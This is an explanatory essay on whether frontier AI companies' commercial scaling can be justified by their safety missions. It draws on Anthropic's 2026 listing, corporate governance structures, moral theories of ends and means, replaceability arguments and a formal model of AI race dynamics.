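# Do the Ends Justify the Means in Building Transformative AI? Mission Drift, Exploitation and the Case for Scaling

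## The companies, their stated missions and the dispute

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and that they are building it to make sure it turns out well for humanity. Critics answer that the companies have abandoned this purpose for money and power, or that they harm contract workers, authors, towns next to data centers, and a public they did not consult. The technology at issue is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The companies' own terms for it include "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "powerful AI" and "superintelligence".

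On November 19, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, became the first major AI lab to list its shares on a stock exchange. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the close of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

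A day earlier the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that, by the organisers' count, it passed 1,000 signatures within a week. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company in September over safety, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). In New York that same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports the promise and legal experts' doubts that a listed company can keep it.

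### What a frontier lab does, and why it costs so much

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced at the end of 2025. To train a model, a lab uses thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts that material well. Some later rounds of training use people's ratings of the model's answers. The lab then sells access to the finished model, which also needs chips to answer customers' requests.

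Computing power, or "compute", is Anthropic's biggest operating expense. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front, so the largest share sale in history would pay for two.

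Anthropic has promised to buy far more than that. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's leases and other deals commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. (Forlini's lower total comes from the October version of the prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares.) Anthropic still loses money under standard accounting rules. Some of the money also circulates between Anthropic and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it.

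Epoch AI examined OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that the final training runs that produce finished models took only a small share of research compute at all three. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas at large scale to learn which ones work, while a company further back can learn from the leader's results and avoid much of that expense.

Staff are expensive as well. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though individual holdings must vary widely. The data also takes human labour, which is much cheaper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes tens of thousands of workers who teach models what a good answer looks like.

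### The founding missions

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would steer its AI research toward whatever was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. The founders wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) reposted that day in *OpenAI Announced*. The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". Donors pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The whole pledge would have paid for nine or ten days of compute at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI now states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

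Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough; some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not get along. Anthropic (2021) said its goal was to do research that would make AI systems more capable, general and reliable, and then to deploy them in a way that benefits people. Its legal purpose was at first to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions of its certificate of incorporation, which Willison (2026) quotes, replace this with "the long term benefit of humanity".

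These two missions expose the companies to different criticism. OpenAI promised at the start to avoid the profit motive, so its later commercial turn at least looks like a broken promise. Anthropic never made that promise. It introduced itself by announcing that it had raised $124 million from investors, and its founders held that commerce and safety go together. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes their view that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A critic who argues that Anthropic betrayed its mission therefore can't rely on its revenue alone, and has to base the case on the word "responsibly" and on the specific safety promises the company has made.

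### Charity, capped profit, public benefit, public listing

OpenAI began as a charity. A charity has no owners and puts any surplus back into its purpose. It has no shares to sell, so it relies heavily on donations. An ordinary company can raise far more by selling shares, but its directors then answer to the shareholders. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors.

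In 2019 OpenAI tried a cross between the two because it had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for compute and staff. It set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the charity, in which investors could earn a limited return. OpenAI (2019) capped the first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the charity would get anything above that.

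A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic has been one from the start. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, in a restructuring that replaced its capped returns with ordinary shares. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's two original co-chairs, fought the restructuring in court.

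OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a public benefit corporation as "required to advance its stated mission". Anthropic says the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Both descriptions can be true, because the law can impose a duty that only shareholders can enforce. But Anthropic's description is the better guide to what an outsider can expect, and this lack of public accountability is why both companies have an extra body to guard the mission.

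At OpenAI that body is the original charity, now the OpenAI Foundation. At the time of the restructuring it held 26 percent of the business, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 percent, but it alone appoints the business's directors and can replace them at any time. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and can appoint four of its seven directors. NPR reported that the trust can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over a safety decision the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control.

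Going public changes who can own a company but not its legal purpose. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, and the company has to publish its finances and the risks it sees, but buyers get little say in how it is run. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, so outside shareholders cannot outvote it. They can still sell their shares, and Tallarita expects the price to fall when a safety decision hurts profits. Employees would lose money too, because so much of their wealth is in shares. On the day of the listing, Amodei took the opposite view of the company's financial incentives, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to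 do the right thing".

### Betraying a mission and exploiting people

Critics of the companies often make two distinct charges together: mission drift and exploitation. Mission drift is a change in what an organisation actually pursues, away from its founding purpose. Pursuing the same purpose in a new way does not count, and OpenAI has consistently defended itself on that basis. In 2019 it presented the capped-profit company as a means to its mission, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote of the latest restructuring that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission". Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person agrees to the deal and gains from it.

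Hao's criticism shows that a company can be accused of exploitation even if it has not drifted from its mission. Hao went to Kenya and met workers whom OpenAI had contracted to read some of the worst material on the internet so that the company could build a filter for its models. These workers would have had the same complaint if OpenAI had hired them on the same terms but had remained a charity, published all its research and earned no money. Hao also objects to the pursuit of AGI itself, so complete loyalty to the founding mission would not answer that objection and might strengthen it.

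The reverse is just as easy to imagine. A company could pay its contractors well, license every book it trains on and compensate the neighbours of its data centers, and then drop a safety promise in order to release a model before a rival does. *The MisAnthropic Statement* comes close to this kind of criticism in its pure form. Its signers accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The text has nothing about workers, authors or communities, although the chief executive of the Authors Guild signed it. (Its complaint that Anthropic races to build a technology it considers dangerous is different again. That would hold even if Anthropic had announced the race on its first day.)

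The charges also require different evidence. Showing drift means comparing founding documents with later conduct, while showing exploitation means finding out what particular people were paid, what they risked and what else they could have done. The same events can be relevant to both. Hao places the filter work in Kenya at a time when OpenAI was trying to expand commercially, so the commercial turn may well have led to it, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

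### Who is arguing with whom

Hao is among the critics who care most about harm already happening to workers, the environment and people whose livelihoods depend on their writing or art. Hao calls the companies "empires", regards the belief in AGI as a matter of faith, and does not expect AI to develop a will of its own. Hao instead favours specialised systems such as AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

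AI safety critics have nearly the opposite worry, that the companies will succeed in building what they describe and then lose control of it. The critics' best-known text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei both signed it in 2023, so the critics and the companies once agreed publicly on the size of the danger, but they disagree about what to do. The protesters outside Anthropic's office in November wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build still more powerful AI on their own. The break with Anthropic is bitter because the company drew most of its early staff from the AI safety community. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This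 is one person's account of colleagues' views, and no survey supports it.

The signers of the safety statement include accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a leading advocate of caution. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see danger in a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. The accelerationists presumably signed because of the lines about power and self-serving regulation, not out of fear of runaway AI. The breadth of the coalition is therefore good evidence that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence for any one of their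 reasons.

The company leaders do not defend racing. In the week of Anthropic's listing, Altman called the rivalry between AI developers "a bad thing" and said the moment called for more caution. Amodei had written in September that building the technology too fast is reckless, but that not building it deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic aims for what Amodei calls "a middle way", which is to build carefully, succeed commercially, and use that success to push other companies to compete on safety too.

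## The argument that the end justifies the means

In his middle way, Amodei defends building and selling ever more capable models as a means to an end, which is for humanity to get through the arrival of transformative AI safely and enjoy what it brings. Karen Hao sees similar reasoning at OpenAI. In an interview with Big Think, Hao said that the company convinces its employees that everything they do is worth it "because the ends justify the means".

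Accusing someone of thinking that the end justifies the means does not by itself show that they are wrong, because nearly everyone thinks that some ends justify some means. A surgeon, for example, may cut a patient open to remove a tumour. People disagree about the conditions under which an end justifies the means, and it is hard to tell whether AI companies meet them without first writing out the companies' reasoning in full.

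### The six premises

The scaling argument is the argument that the end justifies building advanced AI quickly and commercially. It has six premises:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon, whoever abstains from building it.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer.
3. To stay at the frontier, such a company has to scale fast, with the capital and revenue that takes.
4. The means break no promise and wrong no one in a way that the end cannot excuse.
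5. The expected good outweighs the harm and the risk.
6. The people who decide can judge all of this reliably.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends premises 1, 2 and 5 fairly directly. Amodei describes a world in which "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (premise 1). Amodei argues that Anthropic can make total AI risk lower than it would be without the company, because rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and will copy practices that attract good recruits (premise 2). The benefits include medical progress and less poverty, and Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small" (premise 5).

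Amodei accepts premise 3 only in a weak form. Amodei writes that a careful company influences its rivals most when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field and that it still has some influence from behind. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and now wants the industry to slow down. Altman's side in OpenAI's 2023 leadership fight made a blunter case for capital. According to Big Think's summary of Hao's book, it argued that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to create AGI.

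The conclusion does not follow without premises 4 and 6, though both are easy to leave unstated. Amodei's opinion that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy" shows why premise 6 is needed, because he is the company's chief executive and is judging his own company.

The premises also depend on each other. Premise 1 shows at most that one company could not prevent the technology by abstaining. Joining in might still not help, since one more builder might just make everyone go faster, so the argument also needs premise 2. But premise 1 makes premise 5 much easier to defend. If transformative AI is coming anyway, a company can ignore whatever harm would have happened without it and count only the difference it makes. If premise 1 is false, the company may have to count the whole danger.

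### What "justify" means in four ethical theories

A consequentialist judges a choice only by its results. In the simplest version, an end justifies a means if no available alternative would have turned out better. The usual objection is the Transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). If nothing else of importance follows from the killing, the simple consequentialist has to approve of it. Some consequentialists avoid this by judging general rules instead of single acts, because a rule that let surgeons kill patients would do great harm. Their critics ask why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

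Consequentialism is stricter with AI companies than it may seem. It treats a broken promise as only one more bad result, but it requires a company to choose the best option available. If the same people could have done more good by growing slowly or working on safety elsewhere, it is not enough that the world is better off with the company than without it.

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person "merely as a means". This still allows people to use each other, as when a customer uses a waiter to get dinner and the waiter uses the customer to get tips. Kant's example of mere use is a borrower who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so. The lender cannot share the borrower's end, which is to get the money and keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* adds that the borrower may have a further end that the lender shares, such as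 curing cancer, but presumably this is not the end that matters. By the same reasoning, a company that deceived someone could not defend itself by pointing out that they both want AI to benefit humanity.

Philosophers still disagree about when using a person becomes merely using them. Christine Korsgaard argues that it does when the user's behaviour prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute. Critics reply that lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain give the stranger no choice, yet hardly seem to do wrong. One way to fix Korsgaard's account is to add that the other person must have a right to the choice. If that is correct, then to judge whether an AI company may train on a book without asking its author, a Kantian must first settle whether the author had a right to decide.

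The doctrine of double effect comes from Catholic theology and concerns acts with both a good and a bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives Joseph Mangan's version, which has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for permitting the bad effect must be serious enough. Under these conditions, a pilot may be allowed to bomb enemy soldiers while foreseeing that bystanders will die, but not to kill the bystanders to frighten the enemy.

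The doctrine of double effect separates harms that critics of AI companies often list together. Noise from a data center is a side effect, because the machines would run just as well if nobody lived nearby. Copying a book to train a model is part of the means, because the model needs the text, though any income the author later loses is a side effect. So if the copying is wrong, it is harder to excuse under the doctrine than the noise. Critics of the doctrine doubt that this distinction matters morally, arguing that a person who goes ahead knowing for certain that harm will follow is no better than one who intends it.

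A threshold deontologist believes that we should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do more good, unless following them would be disastrous. On this view, it might be wrong to torture one innocent person to save two others but permissible to do so to save a thousand. Nobody has explained convincingly why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. The view also has strange implications near the threshold. If the number of people in danger is one short, it may seem permissible to put one more person in danger so that killing an innocent person to save them all becomes permissible.

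This theory suits the scaling argument best of the three that constrain what people may do for a good end, because the companies say humanity's survival may be at stake. But even a huge danger releases a company from a promise only if breaking that promise would avert the disaster or make it noticeably less likely.

The four theories therefore need different things from the premises:

| Theory | Premises 1–3: the company makes a difference, and has to scale to make it | Premise 4: no inexcusable wrong | Premise 5: the good outweighs the harm |
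| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequentialism | Needed as evidence for premise 5 | Not needed separately | Needed, in comparison with every alternative |
| Kantian ethics | Cannot excuse using someone merely as a means | Needed, and no end excuses a breach | Cannot excuse a breach |
| Double effect | Needed to show that the harm is unavoidable | Needed: the harm must be a side effect | Needed |
| Threshold deontology | Needed if the company breaks a rule | Needed, but a disaster can excuse a breach | Needed, by a very wide margin if the company breaks a rule |

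The Kantian row is the most awkward for the companies. Deontologists typically hold that a person may not commit a wrong even to prevent others from committing more wrongs of the same type. So if racing towards a dangerous technology is wrong, a company cannot defend its own racing by saying that it makes its rivals race less recklessly. It has to show that what it does is not wrong.

Premise 6, about reliable judgement, matters to all four theories, but not equally. A Kantian can often judge an act without making predictions, since a person can know that a promise is false without forecasting anything. Consequentialists and threshold deontologists depend on predictions. Threshold deontologists have a further problem, because a high enough estimate of the danger suspends the ordinary rules, and the people making that estimate may profit from the answer.

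### The conditions of a lesser-evil defence

Philosophers and lawyers have worked out in some detail when a person may infringe someone's right for a greater good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls this a lesser-evil justification. The standard example is an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it kills a single workman. The workman has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed, so the good has to exceed the harm by a lot. This is also why many people think that those who cause such harm owe their victims compensation.

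The defence usually has four conditions:

- **Necessity:** the person cannot achieve the good without doing some harm of this kind.
- **Prospect of success:** the harmful act has a reasonable chance of achieving the good.
- **Proportion:** the harm is not excessive compared with the good.
- **No better alternative:** no less harmful option would do the job well enough.

Many writers treat the last condition as part of necessity. Just war theorists use much the same list. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that a just war requires a hope of success because, without it, the war's destructiveness serves no purpose.

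Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, shows why necessity and proportion should not be confused. Necessity is mostly a prediction about what will happen if one does or doesn't act, while proportion compares the value of two things. In the English case of Dudley and Stephens (1884), two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court still refused to call the killing the lesser evil. Uniacke also describes the opposite case, in which someone smashes a car window with a valuable antique club to rescue children from the heat. The damage is small compared with the children's lives, but it is unnecessary because an ordinary brick would have worked as well.

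The size of the stakes therefore bears on proportion (premise 5) in the scaling argument, but it cannot show that scaling is necessary. That has to be shown through premises 1 to 3, which are predictions about rivals, research and money.

An everyday case shows how the conditions work. Ruth lends Tom her car, and Tom promises to return it by noon because Ruth has a job interview. On the way back he finds a cyclist bleeding badly by the road. He drives the cyclist to the hospital, so Ruth misses the interview.

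Tom has a good defence if no ambulance can come in time, but not if a doctor with a car has already stopped to help, even though a life is still worth far more than an interview. If the cyclist has only a scraped knee, the injury is too minor to justify breaking the promise. If Tom knows the road to the hospital is flooded, he breaks his promise for nothing. Suppose Tom could have phoned Ruth, who would have taken a taxi. He was still right to drive the cyclist to the hospital, but he didn't need to make Ruth miss the interview.

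Helen Frowe imagines two trolleys, each heading for a different group of five people, and a bystander who has time to divert only one. The first can go down an empty track, but the second can only go down a track where it will kill a workman. Diverting the second is the only way to save the five people in its path, but it seems wrong, because the bystander could save as many people by diverting the first, without killing anyone. An AI company that accepts this has to compare scaling with anything else it could do that would improve safety as much, not only with other ways of staying at the frontier.

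Tom's sincerity also matters, because he meant to return the car and so did not make a false promise, as Kant's borrower did. If he had lied to get the car, planning to keep it, a Kantian would object however many cyclists he saved. Founders who sincerely make a promise and later break it under pressure also do something different from founders who never meant it. Hao has come to think that OpenAI's founders wanted to dominate AI from the beginning, which is a more serious charge than saying they changed course.

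### Trotsky, Dewey and the need for evidence

The best-known exchange about ends and means was between Leon Trotsky and John Dewey. In 1937 Dewey headed a commission in Mexico that examined the charges Stalin's government had made against Trotsky and found him not guilty. In *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), Trotsky argued that only an end can justify a means, and that the end itself needs justifying. His end was to increase humanity's power over nature and to abolish the power of some people over others.

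Trotsky allowed only what "really leads to the liberation of mankind", and he thought this ruled out many methods. He believed workers had to free themselves, so a revolutionary party must not deceive them, teach them to worship leaders or "attempt to make the masses happy without their participation". He did not object to deceiving the party's enemies. Critics who complain that AI companies are remaking the world without consulting the public want to place a similar limit on the companies, one that even a defender of revolutionary violence accepted.

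Dewey (1938), in *Means and Ends*, agreed that only consequences can justify a means, but he distinguished two senses of "end". An end can be the consequences an action actually has, or it can be what he called the end-in-view, the idea of those consequences that guides a person's action, as the idea of a house guides its builder. Dewey wrote that the maxim that the end justifies the means has a bad reputation because people treat the end-in-view as the justification and then feel no need to examine what their means will actually cause. Sincerely believing that the means will work isn't enough, because people also need grounds for that belief.

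Dewey accused Trotsky of this mistake. Trotsky had deduced his means, class struggle, from a supposed law of history. Dewey compared this to a doctor deducing the only possible treatment from a law of biology and then no longer studying patients. Class struggle might still be a good means, but Trotsky had to show this by comparing its results with those of other methods.

Dewey complained that Trotsky never judged class struggle itself by its results. The criticism is largely fair, although Trotsky did look at results when it suited him. He rejected assassination by lone terrorists because, he argued, theory and experience both showed that it could not replace a mass movement. Trotsky wanted to answer Dewey, but according to Novack (1965) the pressure of other work prevented him.

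A lab leader can make Trotsky's mistake by reasoning that AI is inevitable, so careful people must build it first, so their company must scale. Each step may be true, but Dewey would want evidence of the effects careful companies have actually had. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is the right kind of evidence, but Amodei has a stake in the claim, and a company can take more interest in a practice without adopting it.

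Amodei also writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Dewey would find this commitment weak because it depends on what the company believes. A commitment that named in advance the particular evidence that would make the company stop would come closer to what he wanted.

### Dirty hands

Tom did the right thing, but he still owes Ruth an explanation and probably some help in getting another interview. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thinks that politics is full of harder cases in which a person acts rightly but is still guilty of a wrong. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) named this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

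In one of Walzer's cases, a decent candidate promises school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss because it is the only way to win an important election. In another, a new leader who has always condemned torture orders the torture of a captured rebel, who probably knows the location of bombs set to explode in apartment buildings within a day. Walzer thinks that both may be doing what they ought to do, that both are guilty, and that their willingness to admit their guilt is how we know they are moral people.

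Walzer's main evidence is the way people defend themselves when they break a moral rule for good reasons. They typically offer both a justification, which denies any fault, and an excuse, which admits one. A utilitarian can reply that guilt is merely a useful feeling, because it makes people slow to break good rules. Walzer answers that anyone who believed this would have no reason to feel guilty, so the feeling would tend to disappear.

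Other philosophers find the position incoherent. It is odd to condemn an act and praise the person who did it, and a leader who has to choose gets no clear guidance from being told that the right option is also a crime. A milder view avoids the paradox. On one reading of W. D. Ross's theory of duty, a duty outweighed by another keeps some force, and the person has to apologise or compensate for not fulfilling it. Robert Nozick similarly suggested that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. This is enough to explain what Tom owes Ruth without claiming that driving to the hospital was wrong.

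Even on the milder view, all six premises of the scaling argument could be true and an AI company could still owe money or an apology to the people it harmed on the way, because premise 4 allows for wrongs that the end excuses. A contract worker or an author can therefore accept the companies' whole case for building AI and still seek compensation or an apology.

Walzer distinguishes politicians from "other entrepreneurs" because they claim to act on everyone's behalf and take risks that endanger other people. The heads of AI companies are entrepreneurs who do both, and no electorate chose them. Walzer would also distrust them if they answered criticism by describing how heavily the responsibility weighs on them. A leader whose only punishment for a wrong is private anguish decides alone how severe that punishment is. Amodei's general admission that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" has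 the same defect, because it doesn't identify any particular wrong or anyone to whom the company owes something.

Walzer would prefer to honour such leaders for the good they did and punish them for the bad, but he saw that there is usually nobody to punish politicians. Companies are easier to hold to account, since a court can order them to pay for a specific wrong if the law recognises it as one.

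## Whether someone else would build it anyway

According to premise 1 of the scaling argument, transformative AI will arrive soon, whoever abstains from building it. People who defend an AI company on this ground usually rely on three separate claims:

- Somebody will build transformative AI soon.
- One company's decision to abstain would change nothing that matters.
- That company may therefore take part.

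Even if somebody is sure to build transformative AI, one company's choice could still affect when it arrives, how many companies are racing and how careful they are. And even if that choice made no difference, it wouldn't follow that the company may build it. Hardly anyone would say that a burglar may take a television because another burglar would otherwise steal it.

### Weapons scientists

According to the replaceability argument, a person may do something because someone else would do it otherwise. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons.

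Glover distinguishes this defence from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as if each bandit had stolen a whole bowl, but no bandit has taken enough from any villager for that villager to notice. Glover argues that when a hundred such acts together cause a harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it. So a lab can't excuse itself by saying that it adds only a little to a danger that many labs create together.

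That answer doesn't refute the replaceability argument, because the weapons scientist's refusal would not reduce the harm even by a hundredth. Glover concedes that if the results really would be the same, side effects included, a consequentialist has no reason to refuse. He considers Alexander Solzhenitsyn's maxim that lies may come into the world, but not through oneself, and worries that people who live by it care more about their own moral purity than about the people the lies hurt.

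Bernard Williams had described a harder case two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously. The colleague admits that he is offering George the job partly because of this man's zeal.

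A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to people's welfare, has to tell George to accept, because his family would gain and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks George would be right to refuse. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself, so he can be obliged to abandon the commitments his life is built on because of what other people plan to do. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. He doesn't claim that integrity should always come first, and in a companion case, where a man can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, he thinks the utilitarian is probably right.

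George's case resembles that of a safety-minded founder of an AI company, but three differences weaken the founder's defence. George would fill an existing vacancy, but a new lab adds a competitor. The founder also has to forecast what whole companies and governments will do, whereas George's colleague knows who the other candidate is. Most importantly, George would do good by working slowly, which a frontier lab can't do because it has to keep up with its more zealous rivals to stay at the frontier.

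Replacement is also rarely complete. When a good researcher turns down a job, the employer may hire someone slightly worse, who then leaves a gap somewhere else. The same is true of companies, so it is usually an exaggeration to say that abstaining would change nothing rather than little. Even a small change could matter a lot when the technology might kill everyone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how a race to build AI could make its participants careless. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability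 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when enmity is zero, but at full enmity (*e* = 1) a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

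Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all teams have chosen the same level of safety *s*. A team that now lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team wins one time in *n*, and a disaster is then *d* more likely, so its expected loss is *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or, if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less safety.

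If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's position depends on how far ahead it is. It can afford safety only up to the point where the second team would rather let it win than overtake it by cutting corners. That level is the size of the lead divided by *e*, again with a maximum of 1. With *μ* set to 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
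| --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that can see a close rival knows that it has no room for caution. An extra team usually makes things worse too. (There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing. The winner of a larger field tends to be more skilled, and can afford slightly more safety.)

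Nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for the real companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the model is a good test of the claim that abstaining changes nothing, because the AI always gets built in the model and abstaining still lowers the chance of disaster. If one of five bitter rivals drops out of a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, it falls from 80 to 75 percent.

A defender of the labs could reasonably reply that the model leaves out what happens to the staff and money of a team that quits, which might go to its rivals. The model also gives every team the same values, so it can't represent the case premise 2 is about, a company that takes more care than the others would.

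### Rivals who would race regardless

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would do better if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the labs this way and quotes OpenAI's Charter, where the company worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI also promises in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

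Some decision theorists think two sides can escape a prisoner's dilemma without an agreement. If the other side reasons as I do, it will probably choose whatever I choose, so I should hold back. On this view, a lab should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, rejects this argument as applied to the AI race. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that some of those in the race say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't count on them to hold back if it does.

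Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. Carlsmith argues that medical and economic benefits don't currently justify developing superintelligence, and that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research advances. On this view, the only viable justification is that someone else might build it instead, but Carlsmith adds that this justification has bad versions too, such as wanting to be "part of the action".

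This makes premise 1 much more important than it looks in most defences of the companies. If Carlsmith is right, a lab that could stop its rivals from building superintelligence but raced them anyway would have no justification for developing it now, however many diseases it hoped to cure. Carlsmith thinks governments and companies could, in principle, solve the problem by making sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

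Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, goes further and denies that the race is a coordination problem. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that racing would be unethical, like littering, if everyone secretly wanted to slow down. But he thinks too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects they would be delighted and find it easier to recruit. He compares the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where fighting back doesn't betray the tigers.

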